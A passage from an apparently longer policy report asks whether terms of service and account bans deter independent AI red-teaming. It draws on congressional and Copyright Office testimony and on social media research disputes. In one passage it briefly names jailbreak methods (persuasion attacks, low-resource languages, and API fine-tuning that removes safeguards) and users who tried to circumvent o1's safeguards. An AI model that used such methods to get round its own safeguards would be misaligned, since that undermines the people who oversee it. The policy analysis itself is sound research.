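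Morgan Reed of the app developers' association said he was disappointed that nobody had answered the email. He thought better communication could solve such problems faster than the government could, and told Longpre, "you could've emailed me". Longpre replied that this wouldn't work for thousands of researchers when a company might have one or two people to answer them. Someone with no affiliation would be unwise to count on a reply when a doctoral student at MIT couldn't get one.

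Longpre also testified that some of his co-authors had feared liability while red teaming Midjourney, and had lost their accounts and their money. This is probably Southen's case again, so treating the *IEEE Spectrum* article, the 2024 paper and the testimony as separate incidents could count the same artist three times.

HackerOne's Ilona Cohen described how researchers can be deterred from reporting a flaw after they have found it. In her example, a customer hires testers to check its software for bias, and they find that the fault is in the underlying language model, which another company owns. The customer has authorized the testing, but the model's owner has not. Cohen said there had been some concern about whether to report such flaws. If the testers don't report the flaw, the company that could fix it may never hear about it.

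The 2024 paper lists similar effects in a table of themes from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. It describes researchers who wait for someone else to go first and then go no further than that person did. Others share their findings only with close contacts, or test text prompts instead of images or tool use, which might reveal more serious problems. The table doesn't name any projects that people gave up. The paper also omits the details of most account suspensions its authors know about, to protect the researchers' anonymity. This is understandable, but it means no one else can count the cases or check whether the company had a good reason.

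Some of the paper's evidence suggests that researchers may have overestimated the risk. It describes OpenAI's enforcement of its usage policy as "often lax", although many researchers were hesitant to test the company's models. An exaggerated fear can stop a project as effectively as a realistic one, but it may be easier to correct.

A written explanation from the Copyright Office removed part of security researchers' fear about their exemption from section 1201, without any change to the rule. They had worried that the word "solely" in the exemption would exclude anyone who published a paper or did the research as part of a job. The Office explained in an earlier round that it would not, and Harley Geiger said at the hearing that the Hacking Policy Council was comfortable enough with this to stop seeking a change. Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy was still concerned about researchers who receive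 bounties.

### Two disputes over social media research

Social media companies have gone further against researchers. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a study of political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw. In October 2020 Facebook demanded in writing that the researchers stop, because its terms prohibited this kind of automated collection, but they refused.

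In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to Facebook's research tools. The company said it was protecting users' privacy in line with its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the settlement didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook did not sue the researchers.

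In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had published reports about hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the reports had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. It accused CCDH of breaching X's terms of service by scraping posts, and of violating the CFAA by using another organization's login to a data analysis service. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, relying partly on a state law against suits that target speech. He found that X had sued to punish CCDH for criticizing it, and perhaps to dissuade other critics. X appealed.

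A dismissal after eight months may not reassure a researcher who would have to pay lawyers until then. In September 2023, while the suit was pending, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers for Reuters about their work on X. The researchers reported 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled projects and 27 that had switched to other platforms. A majority feared that X would sue them over their findings or use of data.

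This survey is more informative than an open letter because respondents reported what had happened to particular projects. But X had also ended free access to its data earlier that year, which would have stopped many of the projects even if it had never sued anyone, and the results don't separate the two causes. People who had lost a project may also have been more willing to answer.

AI researchers are in some ways easier to stop. The Ad Observatory's volunteers could record ads through their own Facebook accounts, whereas the researcher in AUDIT can't send a prompt without an open account. However, AI companies sell access to their models, so researchers are also customers. Longpre testified that the researchers he had spoken to were paying for the accounts they lost.

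### Why published research doesn't settle the question

A skeptic can point out that terms of service haven't stopped safety research, since a large body of red teaming has been published. Longpre and colleagues cite attacks that rely on persuasion or use languages with little training data, as well as retraining through the company's own API that removes a model's safeguards. Elazari told the Copyright Office that there were thousands of papers on auditing AI and other algorithms.

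The number of published papers doesn't show how many studies researchers abandoned or never started. Their choice of topics and models may be better evidence, since researchers who fear being banned should avoid tests that are likely to get their accounts banned and prefer models they can run themselves. Longpre and colleagues found that much red teaming concentrated on Llama, but its downloadable weights would attract researchers even without the threat of bans. OpenAI's models were the other popular choice, although the company's terms prohibited much of this work.

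Published studies can also be smaller or slower than their authors wanted. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their audit of chatbot websites slowly, partly to avoid triggering bot detectors. A list of completed research would show their audit as a success without showing what they might have done under looser limits.

OpenAI's wider safe harbor of 2024 is an imperfect natural experiment. Analysts could compare how often researchers studied its models before and after the change, and do the same for companies that offered no safe harbor. But OpenAI also released new models and sent out the o1 warnings that year, and either could have changed the number of studies.

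Counting penalties doesn't show how much research has been deterred either. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. If one in 10,000 belonged to a good-faith researcher, that would be 145 accounts, but at one in a million it would be only one or two. Outsiders don't know the share, and Anthropic may not know it. A ban also doesn't necessarily deter a researcher, as Southen showed by opening new accounts.

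More than 350 people signed the open letter, which shows that concern is widespread but not how many projects were deterred. Longpre and colleagues describe the signers as researchers, practitioners and advocates, so some of them may never have planned a test that a company could punish. People can also support legal protection without having changed their own plans.

Even asking researchers directly might not produce a reliable answer. A researcher who drops a study may have been short of money, doubtful about getting it published and nervous about the terms at the same time. In a survey about legal fears, she may remember her concern about the terms best.

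### Account rules or legal definitions?

In the AI cases recorded in this report, no company, prosecutor or court told anyone that their work did not qualify as research. The disputes were about terms of service and accounts.

| Case | What the company objected to | Would a legal research exception have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Prompts that broke OpenAI's terms | Probably not, since OpenAI brought no hacking claim |
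| Southen | Midjourney gave no reason | No, because Midjourney could still have closed his accounts |
| Boucher | No known explanation | No, for the same reason |
| Users who probed o1 | Attempts to circumvent safeguards | It would not have protected their access |
| @log4j | "Cyber abuse", which OpenAI later called a mistake | No, because he needed a way to correct the mistake |
| Longpre's lab | OpenAI never answered the email | Possibly, by reducing the fear of liability |

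Longpre's lab is the only case where the law clearly contributed to the hesitation. Even there, an exception would have solved only part of the problem, because the lab was also worried about what would happen after a suspension. Geiger told the Copyright Office that terms of service were in many ways "beside the point", since a company can suspend someone who hasn't broken them. That supports his request for protection from liability, but it also means that the usual kind of research exception would not have kept these accounts open.

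The public record may still understate how much legal definitions matter. A user who loses an account can post the notice the same day, but a definition usually has its effect earlier and in private. A university's data protection officer might reject a proposal, or a researcher without an institution might learn that an exception covers only "research organizations" and choose another topic. Neither the officer nor the researcher has much reason to tell a journalist. Researchers without an affiliation have the most to lose from such definitions, and they are less likely than a lab at MIT to have someone testify about their effects.
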